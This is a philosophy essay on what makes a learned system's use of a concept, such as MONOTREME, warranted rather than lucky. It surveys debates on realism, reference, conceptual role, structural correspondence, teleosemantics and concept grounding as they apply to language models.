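# Epistemic Warrant for Concept Use in Learned Systems

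## What correct use of a concept requires beyond a true answer

Epistemic warrant is whatever makes a correct judgement more than a lucky one. Philosophers have mostly studied it in people, asking, for instance, what separates someone who knows that the train leaves at nine from someone who guesses nine and happens to be right. The same question arises for learned systems, which learn how to sort things from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include a program that labels chest scans and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such systems give many correct answers, but whether those answers are warranted is a separate and harder question.

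The example throughout is the concept of a monotreme, a mammal that lays eggs. The living monotremes are the platypus and the echidnas, spiny insect-eaters of Australia and New Guinea. Capitals mark the concept, MONOTREME, as distinct from the animals. A concept is a reusable component of judgements that picks out a thing, kind or property. A judgement applies a concept to something and can be true, such as that the echidna is a monotreme, or false, such as that the hedgehog is. A means of application is one way of telling that a concept applies. A zoologist has several for MONOTREME, such as watching a female lay an egg and later feed the young on milk, or examining a skeleton. Most people who use the word have never met an echidna and have only what others told them, perhaps in a paragraph of a school book, and what they can infer from it.

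A language model also learns MONOTREME from text, but by a different route, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of numerical weights. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1). Training on up to trillions of words gradually adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. After enough sentences about platypuses, "mammal" becomes a likely continuation of "the platypus is an egg-laying". Developers then use sample conversations and human rankings of answers to train the model to answer questions, a stage called post-training. No one writes a definition of monotremes into the weights at either stage.

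### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a pupil says, or a system outputs, that the echidna is a monotreme. One can ask whether the concept of a monotreme picks out anything, whether it is true of the echidna, and whether applying it here is warranted.

A concept is empty if it picks out nothing, like PHLOGISTON, which was meant to pick out a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. A concept can also be equivocal, as JADE was before mineralogists found that the name covered two different minerals. An adequate concept picks out exactly one real thing, kind or property, but it can still be misapplied. MONOTREME is adequate, for example, but someone who applies it to the hedgehog makes a false judgement.

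A guess can be true without being warranted. Suppose a pupil knows what monotremes are but knows nothing about echidnas, hedgehogs, pangolins or armadillos. Asked which of the four is a monotreme, the pupil picks blindly and has a one in four chance of correctly answering "echidna". A pupil who gives that answer understands the concept and makes a true judgement, but had no more warrant for "echidna" than for "pangolin".

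A less obvious case, closer to what goes wrong in learned systems, would be a system that labels every Australian mammal a monotreme because its training text mentioned monotremes mostly in passages about Australia. It would label the platypus and the echidna correctly and get full marks on a test with no other Australian mammals, but it would also call a kangaroo a monotreme. Millière and Buckner treat this as a general hazard in testing language models. A model can do well because the test items, or near copies of them, were in its training text, or because it relies on a surface regularity that happens to go with the right answers. A trivial change to the question then lowers its performance. They conclude that success on a task is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further cases can overturn it.

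Kant raised the general question in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he asked what gives us the right to use a concept, as distinct from how we came to have it.

### Truth that can outrun the evidence

A lucky guess can be true but unwarranted whatever theory of truth we accept. Realism, here the view that whether a concept applies does not depend on anyone's ability to find out, makes the gap between truth and warrant wider and permanent. For example, if a small furry animal died in a swamp a hundred million years ago and left no trace, the realist holds that it either was or was not a monotreme, even though nobody will ever have evidence either way.

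Wright (1976), in *Truth Conditions and Criteria*, splits this position into two theses. The first is that a sentence's meaning is a matter of the conditions under which it is true, and not necessarily of the conditions that justify someone in asserting it. The second is that truth is "transcendent", meaning that a condition beyond any actual or possible verification can make a sentence true or false. If both hold, the fact that makes a judgement true is different from the facts that put a judge in a position to make it, and can hold without them. A guess about the swamp animal may be right even though nobody could have warrant for it. A judge might also gather all the evidence there is, reason from it without error, and still be wrong.

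Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language and logic, opposed this picture. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, he developed the idea that understanding a sentence means being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. On this view, truth stays tied to the conditions that justify an assertion. His model was intuitionism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics which holds that to claim a proposition is true is to claim that it has a proof. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and nobody has found a proof or a counterexample. A realist thinks the conjecture might be true even if no proof exists, because each of the infinitely many even numbers might be such a sum. For an intuitionist, only a proof could make it true, and if neither a proof nor a counterexample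 exists, it has no truth-value.

The disagreement extends to which inferences are valid. If P implies R and not-P also implies R, classical logic lets us conclude R immediately, since either P or not-P must hold. An intuitionist has to prove one of the two first. Someone who applied Dummett's view to extinct animals could not assume that the swamp animal either was or was not a monotreme.

Even if truth depends on available evidence, as Dummett holds, someone can guess correctly without being entitled to the answer. Evidence that echidnas lay eggs is plentiful, so "the echidna is a monotreme" is true for Dummett as it is for the realist, but a pupil who picked the answer blindly still has none of that evidence. Dummett's view does narrow the gap between correctness and entitlement by ruling out the swamp case, in which a concept is applied correctly but nobody could ever be entitled to apply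 it.

The realist's commitment is limited in two ways. First, Dummett saw realism as a series of separate disputes, one for each kind of subject matter, so a person can be a realist about the past but not about arithmetic. Realism about MONOTREME requires only that there be facts about animals that hold whether or not anyone discovers them, which most zoologists would accept. Second, realism involves more than bivalence, the principle that every statement is determinately true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article treats bivalence, where we do not know that the evidence would always suffice, as resting on the belief that truth can transcend evidence. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, is more careful. Someone who accepts bivalence for statements that we cannot always decide must admit that we cannot guarantee that truth and decidable truth coincide. Concluding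 that they could differ takes a further step, which an intuitionist would distrust. So bivalence alone does not imply that truth can lie beyond all possible warrant, as the thesis of transcendent truth does.

If truth does not supply warrant, something else must, and there are two kinds of candidate. Externalist warrant comes from facts about how a judgement was formed, which the judge need not know. A reader's judgement about echidnas might have it because the reader has a good memory and learned from a school book based ultimately on zoologists' observations, even if the reader has never considered either fact. Reliabilism, which places warrant in the reliability of the process, is the best-known theory of this kind. Internalist warrant comes from reasons the judge can access and cite, such as that the echidna lays eggs and feeds its young on milk. The usual reference is Wilfrid Sellars,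 who held that knowing something involves being able to justify what one says. A judge can have either kind of warrant without the other. One pupil may correctly remember what a good book said but be unable to give any reason for it, while another may give excellent reasons that all come from a hoax that happened to be right about echidnas.

### How far a system can look for itself

How far a learned system can check its answers against the world depends on the system and on which part of it one means. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes the bare model from the whole system that engineers build around it. The bare model only maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. When someone asks it what an echidna is, its output is, in an important sense, an answer to the question of which words are likely to follow theirs in human text. A person asked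 about the echidna can look at one, consult a book, ask someone who knows, think the matter through or argue it out with others. These are means of applying the concept. The bare model has no outside reality against which to measure its words and no way to test them against the agreement of other speakers. Shanahan concludes that talk of checking makes sense only for the whole system.

The simplest whole system is a chatbot. Shanahan's later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), describes it as two loops around the model, an inner one that repeatedly samples words to build a reply and an outer one that alternates between the user's turns and the system's. Unlike the model alone, the chatbot has behaviour, but it still can't go over to a pot that someone points to across the room and see whether there is water in it, or look at the animal under the hedge. It can work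 from the user's description and corrections, but both are testimony.

Training on images gives a system something like sight. Shanahan warns that if such a model labels a picture "dog", there is no guarantee that the dog produced the label. A kennel in the background may have produced it, and a picture of a kennel alone might get the same label. He says this is because the model has only a correlation between words and things, and no causal connection. That contrast seems too sharp. The pixels do cause the label, though they may be the wrong pixels, and a person who glances at a photograph can make the same mistake. But the person can walk round the kennel to check, which a fixed image model cannot do. The concept MONOTREME raises another difficulty. A photograph of an echidna shows a snout and spines, which hedgehogs also have, and very rarely shows an egg. So a picture lets the system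 apply the concept based on what echidnas look like, and it learned to link that appearance to the word "monotreme" from captions that people wrote.

Web search gives a system more testimony. Shanahan considers a system that regularly consults a trustworthy site and updates its model to match. He grants that talk of belief then becomes more compelling for the system as a whole, though the model inside has no more access to the world than before. The pages may be newer than the training text, and disagreement between them can expose an error, but comparing them would not reveal an error they had all copied from one source.

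Whether a system can check its use of a concept depends on the concept as much as on the system. Shanahan lists running computer code among the things a language-model system can do. This allows a check in the full sense for PRIME NUMBER, because the system can run a program that tries the divisors and doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. No program of that kind can show the same system whether an animal lays eggs.

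Sensors and instruments do the most to help a system check whether a concept applies. In SayCan, a robot that Shanahan discusses, a language model scores possible actions by how useful they would be for an instruction such as clearing up a spill. A separate perceptual module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently feasible, for instance whether a sponge is within reach, and the system combines the two estimates to choose an action. The system as a whole therefore does check its surroundings, but its language model learned from text alone and plays only a small part in what the robot does, so Shanahan advises as much caution here as with a chatbot. A system with a camera in a burrow or a DNA sequencer could apply MONOTREME in a way that depends much less on what anyone wrote about the animal in front of it.

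Systems in 2026 tend to combine several of these. Millière and Buckner describe models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and "agents", which combine a language model with external tools and databases. For the concept MONOTREME, the chain of reasoning adds inference, and the databases add testimony and a faster way to compare it. Neither lets the system observe an echidna unless someone has also connected it to an instrument that can detect one.

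### Whether there is a concept there at all

A language model may have no concepts or beliefs, in which case it has nothing to warrant. Shanahan is often read as saying so, since he wrote that the bare model does not "really" know anything. In a later note, he rejects this reading and explains that his claim was about when the word "belief" is apt. He thinks it becomes more apt, with fewer caveats, as a system gains ways to find things out and to change what it does as a result.

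Others object to arguing from the training task. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a trained model only predicts tokens because training rewards token prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue from experiments on models' internal activity that language models have robust internal representations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity, and these recovered the contents of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. The experiment shows that text can yield internal representations,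 but because Othello is a closed world with a few rules, it shows much less about how well text yields representations of animals.

The most developed proposal about concepts comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), he describes concepts as the freely recombinable elements of the thoughts we have when we deliberate, and says that in people they also connect those thoughts with special-purpose systems for perception, movement, emotion and spatial layout. *Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) illustrates the value of this connection with experiments in which people had to predict when water would spill from a tipping glass. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, but those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. The concept had given the people who imagined it access to information in their motor system that they could not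 have put into words.

In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher treats this connection as a test that a system must pass to have concepts, and argues that language models fail it because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender and so cannot simulate doing so. The test shows a real difference between the two learners that acquired MONOTREME from text. A pupil who has only read about echidnas can still picture a spiny animal curled round an egg, because EGG and SPINE are tied to things the pupil has seen and touched, whereas a text-only model has no concepts tied to perception in this way.

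Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, replies that he does not make the connection with perception a requirement. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined more or less widely. If having concepts requires only general-purpose recombination, then young children, some computational systems and perhaps some animals have them, but far fewer do if it requires the whole human apparatus. He allows that a model which has learned from text how the colours resemble one another might count as having a special-purpose representation of colour. But he maintains that current chatbots lack the human way of thinking, in which general reasoning and special-purpose simulation work together. Shea's position seems better. The connection with perception explains a good deal about what people can do with MONOTREME, and it would explain just as much if we called the model's version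 a concept too.

We can ask about warrant without first settling whether a system's output applies a concept. If the output does apply MONOTREME to the echidna, we can ask what makes it more than a lucky guess. If it is only a string of words that a reader takes for a judgement, the reader makes the judgement based on that string, and whether that judgement is warranted still depends in large part on how the system produced the string.

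## How a concept learned from data comes to be about something

A judgement can be correct or incorrect only if it is about something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Even if a bat is stuck in a window nearby, the ant hasn't got anything right, because nothing connects its trail with bats or windows. Similarly, "the echidna is a monotreme" is correct only if "echidna" picks out echidnas and "monotreme" picks out monotremes. Philosophers call this relation *reference*.

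A system that learned MONOTREME from text has had no direct contact with monotremes, so it is not obvious what connects its concept to the animals. Proposals include causal contact with the animals, the concept's relations to other concepts, a history of use inherited from human speakers, an internal structure that matches the world, and a function that training gives to the system's internal states. Whatever the connection is, it must allow for error. If a system calls a hedgehog a monotreme, it should count as wrong about hedgehogs, not as right about some wider group of animals that includes them.

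### The octopus and the coconut

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper on natural language understanding, makes the best-known argument that text alone cannot supply this tie. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which and remembers a vast number of them. It then breaks the cable and answers A itself, with the kind of signals B would have sent. When A writes about coconuts, the octopus can reply sensibly, but if it had to find a coconut, it would not know what to look for. Bender and Koller think a system trained only on text is in the same position, because it has only the signs and their order, which they call form, and cannot get from there to what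 the signs stand for. Millière and Buckner trace the worry to Harnad, who argued in 1990 that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more words.

The octopus cannot recognise a coconut, but people refer to things they cannot recognise. Many who use the word "monotreme" could not tell an echidna from a hedgehog, and when they confuse the two, they are making a mistake about monotremes.

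The octopus also has some causal contact with coconuts, because the coconuts on the beach led A to write the word. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a large obstacle to an indirect link of this kind, because people write so often about absent, past, possible and fictional things that a word's appearance is a poor sign that the thing is nearby. Almost everyone who has written "platypus", for example, had no platypus in sight. If reference required words and things to occur together, text would provide very little of it.

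### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although there can be no such machine. Their most useful example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use scents instead of paper. Nobody who learned the term had these in mind, yet all of them would be stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. The concept depends on its connections with PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. Theories that explain meaning by such connections are called conceptual role theories.

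If such a theory is right, text is good evidence of what concepts mean. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can infer the concepts from the writing, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Piantadosi and Hill also point to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often correctly positions the parts of a protein that would surround one. A language model picks up much of the role of MONOTREME. It will connect "monotreme" with "mammal", "lays eggs" and "platypus", and it will usually deny that monotremes bear live young.

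It is less clear whether this makes the concept about monotremes, and Millière and Buckner list several doubts. If all of a concept's connections contribute to its meaning, any change of mind about platypuses could change the meaning of every related word. The philosopher Ned Block, whose version of the theory they discuss, also required the connections to run between perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

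Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more basic objection, with "and" as the example. Logicians describe its role with two rules. From A together with B, we can conclude "A and B", and from "A and B", we can conclude either part. An electrical circuit whose output is at high voltage only when both of its inputs are fits the same pattern, but no one thinks the circuit has the concept of conjunction. The pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B already stand for something that can be true or false, so the role cannot give A and B their subject matter.

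Empty concepts raise a further problem for a realist. PHLOGISTON had a rich role in eighteenth-century chemistry: metals contained it, burning released it, and air that had absorbed too much of it put out a flame. A model trained on the chemists' books could learn these connections as easily as it learns those of MONOTREME, and nothing in the two roles shows that only MONOTREME refers to something real. Piantadosi and Hill do not deny that reference matters for some words, but they treat it as an optional part of a word's role. They add that the right connections allow a person to work out what a word refers to. This is true only if some of the person's concepts already refer. "Mammal that lays eggs" singles out the monotremes for someone whose MAMMAL and EGG are about mammals and eggs. Conceptual role cannot provide these starting points, though a few may be enough. Piantadosi and Hill cite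 Patel and Pavlick (2021), in which language models needed only a few examples tied to the real domain to line up the rest of their structure with it.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

A speaker's words may refer to things because of how other speakers have used them. According to Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone gives a thing a name, others pick the name up, and each later speaker refers to the thing through this chain of use, however little they know about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was in fact Kurt Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says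 something false about Peano, so she refers to him even though the only thing she believes about him is wrong.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may be able to do the same, because the words in its training text have a history of use. People used "Peano" to talk about Peano and "monotreme" to talk about monotremes, and the model took the words over from them. The same applies to the octopus, since A and B were already using "coconut" to talk about coconuts.

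Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that history matters but deny that it is enough without an intention. Kripke himself required that people who pick up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Ambiguous words seem to need more specific intentions. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. They argue that a language model cannot mean either kind of bat, because its training teaches it to predict tokens, and the letters b-a-t get the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever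 bat the text is about.

The point about vectors holds only for the first step of the computation. According to Millière and Buckner, the model starts with a generic vector for each token and then refines it layer by layer using the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The initial encoding therefore does not rule out that the model means one or the other, although the different later vectors are not enough to prove it.

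Several philosophers whom Millière and Buckner survey try to explain how a language model's words can refer without appealing to the model's intentions. Koch (2025) argues that the model's design can take the place of intentions, because developers build it to continue the patterns of past use. Pepp (2025) thinks that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare the outputs with photocopies, which have meaning even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its meaning because the machine preserves the text, whereas a language model composes something new. They imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training data stayed the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained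 on English, so the meanings of the words would have made no difference to what it learned.

This is a good argument against saying that meaning guides a model's outputs, but not against saying that a model's words borrow their reference from the community that used them. Externalists about reference think that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. They would expect two models with the same weights to refer to different things if their words came from different communities.

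Koch's proposal seems the most promising for a word like "monotreme". The aardvark example shows that a speaker can break the chain by giving a name a new use, but a model that continues the old use does not do that. The proposal is weaker for a name such as "Muhammad", which millions of people share, because there are many chains and something has to select one. It also does not explain names that a model makes up, such as names for the parts of a picture it has drawn with keyboard characters. Lederman and Mahowald raise this difficulty themselves.

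Borrowed reference does allow for error. A system that calls every Australian mammal a monotreme is misusing a word whose meaning other people fixed. But this concerns the words in the system's output. It doesn't show whether anything inside the system is about monotremes, and a concept is supposed to be a component that the system can reuse across judgements.

### Structure that matches the world

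Researchers have found patterns inside language models that resemble parts of the world. Williams explains why this might matter with an example from the rat's brain. The hippocampus contains "place cells", each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the relations between cells mirror the relations between places, as on a map. In several models of how mammals plan a route, the brain uses this map to find the shortest way to a goal.

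In a language model, the activity of a layer with n units is a point in an n-dimensional space, so researchers can test whether the distances between such points correspond to anything outside the model. In a study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues (2021) did this for colours in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained on text. They gave the models prompts containing colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and recorded the activity each prompt produced. They then compared these patterns with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional scheme in which colours that look alike lie close together. They found a modest but statistically significant match with each of two methods of analysis. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

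*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a standard score to compare the similarities among colours in each layer of several families of models with those in CIELAB, a colour space designed to reflect how colours look. Agreement was highest at an intermediate stage and collapsed in the deeper layers, which the paper attributes to the demands of predicting the next token. Peak agreement was three to four times as high for English descriptions that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", as for those that do not, such as "dull teal". The match with how colours look therefore depends heavily on which words people use to describe them.

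That dependence supports one of Williams's two reasons for caution. A match with the colours may be a by-product of a match with the statistics of colour words, which resemble the colours because people who can see wrote the text. A model that had captured only the statistics would show much the same geometry. His other reason is that matches can arise by chance. Distances between points in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't mean the frog was thinking about asteroids. Williams therefore requires a system to exploit the match. Its processing has to depend on the internal structure, and its success has to depend on how well that structure fits what it is supposed to be about.

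Some experiments show that processing depends on such structure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models add a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". The researchers extracted this vector and added it while a model processed other prompts. Where the model would have produced "China", it could now produce "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the right city moved up the ranking of likely answers without reaching the top, and in 37 per cent of cases the intervention had no effect.

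Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activity towards or away from the state that the probes associated with the city's true position. Pushing it away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in, while pushing it closer helped only a little.

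Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models' internal geometry fits real locations better than word statistics, so their result does not show which of the two the models rely on. Williams suggests adjusting a model's geometry to fit either countries' real capitals or the cities that text most often pairs with them, and seeing which change helps the model more. Australia's capital is Canberra, for example, but text probably pairs the country with Sydney more often.

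But this requires knowing what the model is supposed to do. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. We cannot determine which task it has from the geometry alone.

### The horse and the cow at night

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. If the concept HORSE is about whatever reliably brings it to mind, and cows at night reliably do, then the concept would really be HORSE-OR-COW-AT-NIGHT and the judgement would be true. The same reasoning would make every mistaken judgement true. Millière and Buckner give the example of a nerve state in a frog that flies usually cause and bees occasionally cause. If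 the state is about FLY-OR-BEE, the frog cannot be wrong, and on most accounts a state that cannot be wrong does not represent anything.

This could happen with a language model. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears when the model reads about platypuses and echidnas, and occasionally when it reads about hedgehogs. They could describe the pattern as MONOTREME, which the model sometimes misapplies, or as MONOTREME-OR-HEDGEHOG, which it always applies correctly. Both descriptions fit every recorded case, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not help researchers choose between them. Conceptual role doesn't settle the choice either. If the model infers "lays eggs" from "hedgehog", we can attribute to it either a false belief about hedgehogs or an unusual concept.

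A judge's expectations about what happens next can reveal a mistake. A person who takes a cow for a horse in the dark expects to see a horse when someone turns on a light, and is surprised to see a cow. The surprise shows that something went wrong by the person's own standards. But the expectation also has to be about something, such as how a horse looks in good light, and we can ask what makes it about that.

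### Functions acquired through training

Another solution is teleosemantics, a group of theories on which a state is about what evolution or learning selected it to track. These theories treat representation much like the function of a heart. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring, and the noise does not. A heart that stops still has this function, which is why we can say that it is failing. Similarly, frogs snap at small black things that fly past, but Williams, following Shea, explains that the habit lasted because enough of those things were flies. A frog that catches something else has made a mistake. Likewise, HORSE is about horses if the capacity to form it lasted because it helped people deal with horses. If so, a cow that triggers HORSE at night does so wrongly.

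Training selects which internal states a language model develops, and Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to show how this lets researchers test for representational error. A model that predicts text well has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", so training favours internal states that track whether the subject is plural. Researchers can train a probe to detect this information in the model's activity, and they can erase the information to see whether the model needs it. Lasri and colleagues (2022) found that erasing it made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Suppose a model wrongly chooses a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe indicates PLURAL at that point, and shifting the activity towards SINGULAR makes the model choose the right verb, there is good reason to think that a false internal representation caused the error.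 Calling the representation false still depends on what training selected the state to do.

However, being plural is a property of words, unlike laying eggs, which is a property of animals. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether it is true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore look to post-training. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, when people rate a model's answers partly for accuracy, training keeps internal states because they helped produce accurate answers. Those states can then acquire the function of carrying information about the world. On this argument, whether a model represents the world depends on its history of selection, so a camera or a robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that Coelho Mollo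 and Millière accept that some models can refer in limited domains without human ratings, and that they take no position on whether a model that refers also understands.

People reward what they believe, so if all the raters thought hedgehogs were monotremes, training would reinforce the mistake. We can then ask whether a state has the function of tracking monotremes or of tracking what the raters call monotremes, which is the disjunction problem again. The frog example suggests answering this by asking what explains the reward. The way the animals reproduce helps explain a rater's approval if the rater checked the answer in a good zoology book, but not if the rater just liked how confident it sounded. Training on ratings can therefore make a model's states be about the world, but only to the extent that the ratings depended on the facts, which will vary by subject. Even good ratings cannot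 separate two concepts that agree on every case so far, as Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates.

### Concepts that fit the world by luck

Even if a system's concept MONOTREME refers to monotremes, the system may apply it by guesswork, and the concept itself may fit the world by luck. The philosopher Carrie Jenkins examined this second kind of luck in a book on arithmetic, *Grounding Concepts* (2008). According to Schechter's (2010) review, she wants to combine three commitments. She is a realist about arithmetic, which means she thinks its truths hold independently of our minds. She thinks we can know them a priori, that is, without relying on empirical evidence. And she is an empiricist, who holds that all knowledge of the mind-independent world ultimately rests on the senses. These seem hard to reconcile, because if no one needs sensory evidence to know that 7 + 5 = 12, it's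 unclear what the senses contribute. Jenkins answers that experience shapes our concepts of 7, 5, 12, addition and equality, and that we can then learn the sum by examining them.

Tennant (2010), in his own review of *Grounding Concepts*, sets out her definitions:

- A concept refers if it represents a real feature of the world.
- A concept is fitting if it refers or is a correct compound of concepts that refer.
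- A concept is accurate if it is fitting and neither it nor any of its parts misrepresents what it refers to in a way that matters for the a priori knowledge in question.
- A concept is grounded if it is accurate and this is not lucky or accidental.

Jenkins models her account of grounded concepts on her account of knowledge, in which a true belief is knowledge if its truth is no accident. To define "no accident", she imagines explaining the case to an outsider, a rational person who knows how people generally come to think things but knows nothing special about this thinker. A concept is grounded if telling the outsider that it is accurate would be enough to give a good explanation of why the thinker has it.

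Jenkins proposes three links between an arithmetical fact and the belief in it. The fact shapes our sensory input, the input shapes our concepts, and the concepts lead us to the belief. The brain may form its concepts from the input, or it may have them from birth and keep those that prove useful when applied to the input. To examine the concepts, we try to conceive of 7 + 5 not being 12, find that we can't, and conclude that 7 + 5 = 12. Jenkins compares grounded concepts with a reliable map. If surveyors measured an island and drew a map, we can learn the distance between two bays by measuring the paper. A novelist who invented an island might happen to draw the same map. We would read off the same distance but learn nothing about the real island.

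The theory might explain how someone with the concept MONOTREME could know, just by thinking, that monotremes are mammals. But it can't explain how anyone knows that the animal under the hedge is a monotreme, because that requires information about the animal as well as a good concept.

Schechter thinks the book is important but doubts that a concept has to come from the thinker's own senses. He asks us to imagine a benevolent neuroscientist who implants an accurate new concept in someone's brain. On Jenkins's theory, that person could not gain knowledge by examining the concept, which Schechter does not find obvious. Whether they could may depend on why the neuroscientist chose it. If the neuroscientist chose it for its accuracy, that accuracy is hardly an accident, whereas a concept chosen at random would be more like the novelist's map.

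In another of Schechter's cases, evolution has hardwired a concept into us because it accurately represents something important. Jenkins denies that such a concept would be grounded, because we normally expect individuals, not species, to be sensitive to the world. Schechter replies that evolutionary explanations are ordinary and would not surprise an outsider. He seems right by Jenkins's own test, since the concept's accuracy explains why we have it. He suggests that she keep the theory of grounding and give up strict empiricism.

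Schechter also worries that the theory makes too much knowledge a priori. Suppose the world were as Newton described it and experience had grounded our concepts of force, mass and acceleration. Examining those concepts would plausibly lead us to believe that force equals mass times acceleration. The theory would then count this law of physics as a priori knowledge, like 7 + 5 = 12.

Tennant is much more critical. He complains that the definitions exclude hardly anything, and quotes Jenkins's own remark that examples of ungrounded concepts are hard to find. He also argues that her method would miss the truth that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. Gödel's work implies that if these axioms are consistent, we can suppose they are inconsistent without contradicting any of them. So we can conceive of their being inconsistent, and a method that relies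 on our failing to conceive of this will not show that they are consistent.

Composite concepts raise a further problem, because a concept can have grounded parts and still match nothing real. A European zoologist in 1760, decades before anyone in Europe had heard of the platypus, could have combined MAMMAL and EGG, both learned from experience, into EGG-LAYING MAMMAL. The same zoologist could have made up FEATHERED MAMMAL from equally grounded parts. Only the first compound turned out to fit any real animals, and this was luck. A realist needs a correct compound to match something real, not just to be well formed, and so must explain why the match is no accident. Experience of the parts cannot explain this. Experience of the combination could, and it did for egg-laying mammals once people had found some. But arithmetic is full of combinations that no one has ever experienced, such as numbers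 with a million digits, and something other than experience would have to ground these. Locke, who also built complex ideas out of simple ones that come from experience, held that the complex ideas of mathematics do not have to copy anything outside the mind, but a realist about arithmetic cannot accept this.

### Sensory input at second hand

Whether a text-trained system can have grounded concepts depends on whether sensory input counts when it reaches the system only through human writing. Arguably it does, because the system's concepts can still depend on what the observed things are like. Naturalists disputed for decades whether the platypus lays eggs, until observers in 1884 found a platypus and an echidna with eggs. Their observations changed what people wrote, and language models now learn their concept of these animals from that writing. If the animals had turned out to bear live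 young, people would have written that instead, and the models would have learned a different concept.

Jenkins's remark about individuals and species counts against this. The sensitivity belongs to the zoologists, because they observed the animals and the model did not. The input she has in mind is also "unconceptualized", meaning that no one has yet sorted it under concepts, whereas a sentence about echidnas is already sorted when the model receives it. A pupil who learns MONOTREME from a book has at least acquired EGG and MILK through the senses, but a text-only model learns even those from other people's descriptions.

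Even so, someone who accepts Schechter's evolutionary case would find it hard to insist on the individual's own senses. If ancestors can do the sensing, it is not clear why zoologists can't. The outsider test is more revealing. The accuracy of MONOTREME partly explains why a model has the concept, since people kept it because it fitted the animals, and the model learned it from them. But the model would have learned PHLOGISTON just as readily from a library of eighteenth-century chemistry, because its first stage of training filters only for what helps to predict text. Other people had to check beforehand whether the concepts in the text fit the world. A model's concept can therefore be grounded at second hand where observation controlled what people wrote, as it did for monotremes, but not where writers copied one another's mistakes. Such grounding, like knowledge from testimony, depends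 on how good the source is.

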